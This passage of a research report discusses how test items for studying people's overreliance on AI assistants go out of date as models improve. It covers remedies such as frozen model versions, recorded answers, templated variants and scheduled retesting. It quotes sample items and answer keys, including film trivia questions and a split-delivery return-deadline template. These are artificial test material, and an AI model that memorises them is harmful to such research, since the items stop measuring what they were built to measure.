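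A model can also remain wrong but start telling users to check its answer, in which case the item no longer tests how people respond to a confident mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out, and that GPT-5's was later 50%. This doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more doubtful, because better accuracy alone could produce such a fall. A model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 85 points when it gets 5% of the questions right, and by 65 points when it gets 25% right.

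Researchers can't tell from accuracy scores alone which items to keep. A higher score for a later model shows that it correctly answers some questions that the earlier model got wrong, but researchers need the answers to individual questions to find out which ones.

Finally, the company may withdraw the target model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' study. Researchers can still use any answers they saved, but they can no longer measure how often the model repeats a mistake.

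### Newer models on the film questions

Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models their six film questions and published one answer from each, dated 9 July 2026. The table compares those answers with the study's answer key.

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the pirate ship's bow | Matches | Matches | Says it varies |
| Agatha's hairstyle | Matches | Matches | Matches |
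| Colour of the team's uniform | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Vehicle Monica drives | Wrong: a scooter | Wrong: no car of her own | Right make, wrong model |
| Colour of the turtle | Matches | Matches | Wrong: purple shell |
| Asenath's pet | Matches | Matches | Matches |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini each matched the answer key on five questions, and Claude matched it on three. Judging from these answers, if a study had used GPT-5.5 live instead of the weaker Step 3.5 Flash, the assistant would have given wrong advice on one item rather than six.

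They say all three newer models failed the question about Monica's vehicle, the hardest of the six. Claude's failure is debatable, because the answer key accepts "a Toyota" as well as the full correct answer, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. Claude named a 2016 Toyota Auris, so a participant who shortened its answer to the make would have got credit.

Search may explain part of the improvement. Claude took its answer about the car from an online database of cars in films, and GPT-5.5 cited trivia and fan sites for its answer about Asenath's cat. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better the newer models would have done from memory. An item can also expire without the model giving the expected answer. When asked about the pirate ship, Claude said that the figurehead changed from one album to the next and offered to look up a particular album, which would give the user a reason to investigate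 further.

One answer per model doesn't show how often each would make the same mistake. To reuse the car question, a researcher would also have to tighten the answer key so that "a Toyota" no longer counted as correct.

### The consulting case since 2023

Every consultant who worked on the brand case with AI used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with the same default settings. This kept the tool constant during the experiment but tied the result to a model that is now more than three years old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues observe that any task may move inside the frontier when a company releases a new model.

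No one appears to have published a rerun of the case on a newer model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't report one when their paper came out in a journal in March 2026, and neither did the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard when it revisited the study to mark its publication.

A first check would cost far less than the original experiment. Someone with the case files could give a current model the instructions, spreadsheet and interview notes in 20 separate conversations and count how often it recommended the wrong brand. If it usually chose the right brand, the case would no longer work as a wrong-advice item with that model. If it still failed, researchers would need new participants to find out whether people still followed its advice.

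Results on other business cases suggest that a current model might well solve the brand case. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases. The best models scored above 87%, and one model family improved by about 23 percentage points in two years. However, the scoring gave partial credit for each element of a good answer, so a model could score well and still reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers at BCG also revised the brand case specifically to defeat GPT-4, so average scores on ordinary cases are weak evidence that a model would solve it.

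### What each remedy costs and preserves

Researchers can slow the expiry of their items, replace them, or save the wrong answers so that expiry matters less.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model version | Low while the company offers it, higher if researchers run the model themselves | Live conversations with the same model | Resemblance to newer assistants |
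| Record its answers | Low | The exact wrong advice | Follow-up questions |
| Write new items each round | High, since every item needs checking and a pilot | Errors that a current model makes | Direct comparison with earlier rounds |
| Generate variants from a template | Moderate, since variants still need a pilot | The same trap with new details | Variety |
| Keep items private | Low | Some protection from training data | Scrutiny by other researchers |
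| Retest on a schedule | Low for each test | Knowledge of which items still work | Nothing, but it doesn't replace expired items |

Freezing a version works best with an open-weight model, because researchers can keep their own copy. With a hosted model, they depend on the company to keep offering that version. Either way, they also have to keep the instructions and tools the same, because a frozen model with live web search can change its answer when someone edits a web page.

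Templates make it less work to produce items whose answers follow a rule. The returned-coat item could become a template in which two parts of an order arrive on different days, and the return falls between the deadline counted from the first delivery and the deadline counted from the last. In one variant, a lamp arrives on 3 March and its shade on 10 March, the policy allows 30 days, and the customer returns the lamp on 5 April. The correct deadline is 9 April, but a model that counts from the lamp's arrival will get 2 April and wrongly refuse the return.

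A program could write hundreds of such orders and calculate every correct answer. But a model that learns to check for split deliveries will solve them all, and so will a participant who has noticed the rule once. Templates therefore protect against memorised answers much better than against real improvement. They also add few distinct items to a study, so researchers shouldn't count 20 versions of the coat problem as 20 independent tests of overreliance.

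Keeping items private also prevents other researchers from checking the answer key for errors. A team could publish half of its items and keep the rest private, so that outsiders could judge the kind of task and the quality of the keys. If a later model did much better on the published half, that would suggest it had seen the answers, provided the two halves were equally hard to begin with. Private items can still leak, since participants may post the questions online and a company that hosts the model may keep what researchers type into it.

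#### Retesting and labelling items

Retesting old items takes less work than writing new ones. Five attempts at each of 60 items require 300 replies from the model. Writing 24 new items and having 30 people try each one requires 720 human answers, plus drafting and checking. Willison quotes Mollick's 2024 advice to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and to try them again whenever a model changes. Overreliance researchers could retest their items the same way, with a fixed number of attempts and a rule for retiring an item. They should also recheck the answer keys of the items that survive, because the share of wrong keys among them rises as the model improves.

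Results are hard to interpret later without a record of what the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% stated when the evaluation was done. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill such gaps.

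A label for the coat item could include the exact model version, the test date, the instructions, whether reasoning and search were on, and how many of the five replies were wrong. A reader in 2028 would then know which assistant failed the item in March 2026 and how to repeat the test.

For most studies, it is probably best to record the wrong answers, retest the items before each new round and add some new ones. Researchers can also repeat a few old items with their recorded answers in every round. Suppose people accept 40% of the wrong answers in one round and 55% in the next, while acceptance of the repeated answers stays at 40%. If the participants are comparable, the new items or the new model's way of arguing probably caused the increase. If acceptance of the repeated answers also rises to 55%, people have probably become more deferential.

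### Do errors from older models still matter?

If no current model makes a particular mistake, a study of how people respond to it may reveal little about how they use AI now. Gringras and Salahshoor provide some support for this concern. They compared the models tested in papers with the best model available at the time, using an index on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one, about 1.3 times the gap between those two Claude models, and this lag was growing by about four points a year. They also estimate that just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than specific models.

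The gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a score on the index. The larger figure depends on estimated dates for many papers, though papers that report their dates may be more careful about choosing a model. More importantly, the audit covers tests of models, which go out of date when the models improve. It doesn't show that findings about people go out of date at the same rate. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they didn't repeat any of the evaluations with newer models.

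The content of the errors is a better reason for concern. Anyone who remembered the film might notice Step 3.5 Flash's mistake about who played Monica. Claude's mistaken answer about the same car named a database and said the car has a four-star rating there for how much a main character uses it. Someone might reject the older answer and accept the newer one. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also deferred to wrong answers more often when the answers seemed to have a supporting citation.

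Researchers who defend the use of older errors want to study human deference, not the reliability of a particular product. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, argue that what matters is the availability of a fluent answer, whatever its subject. The long history of automation bias also supports this view. Students in the 1999 flight simulation followed false directives from a simple aid that couldn't argue for its advice, so deference doesn't depend on the flaws of one generation of language models.

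The experiments by Anthis and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, and older research on vigilance, also suggest that people defer more when they see fewer errors. But none of these studies directly shows that deference is growing as models improve. In Jones and colleagues' study, the assistant's track record mattered only when participants learned the right answers, which real users often don't. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would disappear to the same degree with an AI that is usually correct.

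How useful an older error is therefore depends on the claim. If a warning label halves how often people accept recorded mistakes from 2023, that is reasonable evidence that the label can work and a good reason to test it with a newer model. But if people accept 40% of those mistakes, researchers shouldn't use that figure to estimate how often people accept mistakes from today's assistants. Researchers could measure how much an error's age matters by randomly showing people either an old or a current model's wrong answer to the same question. Similar acceptance rates across a range of items would justify reusing old recordings more widely.

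### Finding errors that people can still judge

Such a comparison requires questions that a current model gets wrong, and these are becoming scarce. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that one familiar kind of test has become obsolete, namely text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. Models now do so well on these that benchmark builders have to give up at least one feature: being text-only, short, easy to grade, or easier for experts than for AI.

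Overreliance researchers have fewer questions to choose from than benchmark builders, because their tasks must also look routine and suit people who may have only a few minutes. In the study of business cases, fewer than 7% of the 615 questions (at most 43) were too hard for every leading model. Any single model would fail more of them, but the models' main remaining difficulty was answering open-ended questions completely. An incomplete answer may be poor without containing a confident mistake for anyone to catch.

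Short trick questions that models get wrong are also becoming harder to find. According to Epoch AI, models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a test made up of trick questions, in about a year and a half. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one old mathematics question, but people get it wrong too. Epoch AI suspects that such mistakes have limited practical relevance, because a model that makes one during a larger task will often catch it later.

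Visual tasks are a promising alternative. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to identify the step in the instructions that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The task is ordinary, and participants can check an answer in the manual. Researchers would still have to measure human accuracy properly and confirm that the models' wrong answers sound confident.

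When ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, came out in 2025, people did much better on it than AI models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while leading models scored below 5%. Individual puzzles with high human success rates could meet the accuracy requirement, but abstract puzzles don't look like routine work. Models also improved rapidly on the previous set, which is a reason to test current models before relying on those early scores.

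Researchers can avoid the shortage by planting errors, since a planted error doesn't require a model to fail. But as models improve, researchers have a harder time arguing that a planted error resembles one that users might see.

#### Longer tasks

Models may still fail on long tasks after mastering each short step. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a simple business over a long period. Every model in the 2025 study had some runs that went wrong and never recovered, and results varied widely from run to run.

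A long task can produce an error that an ordinary person can judge. Suppose an agent manages a small shop's stock for a month and reports a profit, but on the ninth day it recorded a delivery that never arrived, and all its later figures depend on that entry. A participant may be unable to manage the shop for a month but can compare the log with the delivery notes. The researcher can record the run so that every participant sees the same error, which could vary between live runs.

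The main drawback is time. If each review takes 40 minutes, a participant might complete four in a session instead of answering dozens of short questions. Spreading 40 different recorded runs across participants would make up for this when estimating the group's average, but researchers would still learn little about any individual. They would also need to record which parts of the log people opened, because never looking at the ninth day is a different mistake from misreading it.

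Work with no single right answer is also hard to grade. Epoch AI suggests that benchmark builders use existing human judging systems, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Such judging can establish how good a piece of work is, but researchers studying overreliance also need to know which mistake a participant should have caught. If the task is to write a report, they could ask for an overall grade and separately score whether the participant noticed one specific factual error.

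#### Expert participants

Researchers can use more of a model's errors as test items if they recruit specialists, who can judge answers that most people can't. A radiologist can assess a scan, for example, and an experienced programmer can find a fault in a large codebase. But specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, and several of the medical studies had fewer than 50 participants. Specialists also often disagree about the right answer, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed, and their results don't show how the general public would respond.

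Recruiting experts helps only while they can still recognise the model's mistakes. Epoch AI recommends that some future benchmarks use problems that no human has solved, such as open questions in mathematics whose solutions a program can verify. Most such problems would be useless for measuring overreliance, because participants couldn't be expected to know that an answer was wrong. The exceptions are problems where checking is much easier than solving. For example, someone who couldn't design the best timetable for a hospital could still notice that the model's timetable assigns one nurse to two wards at the same time.
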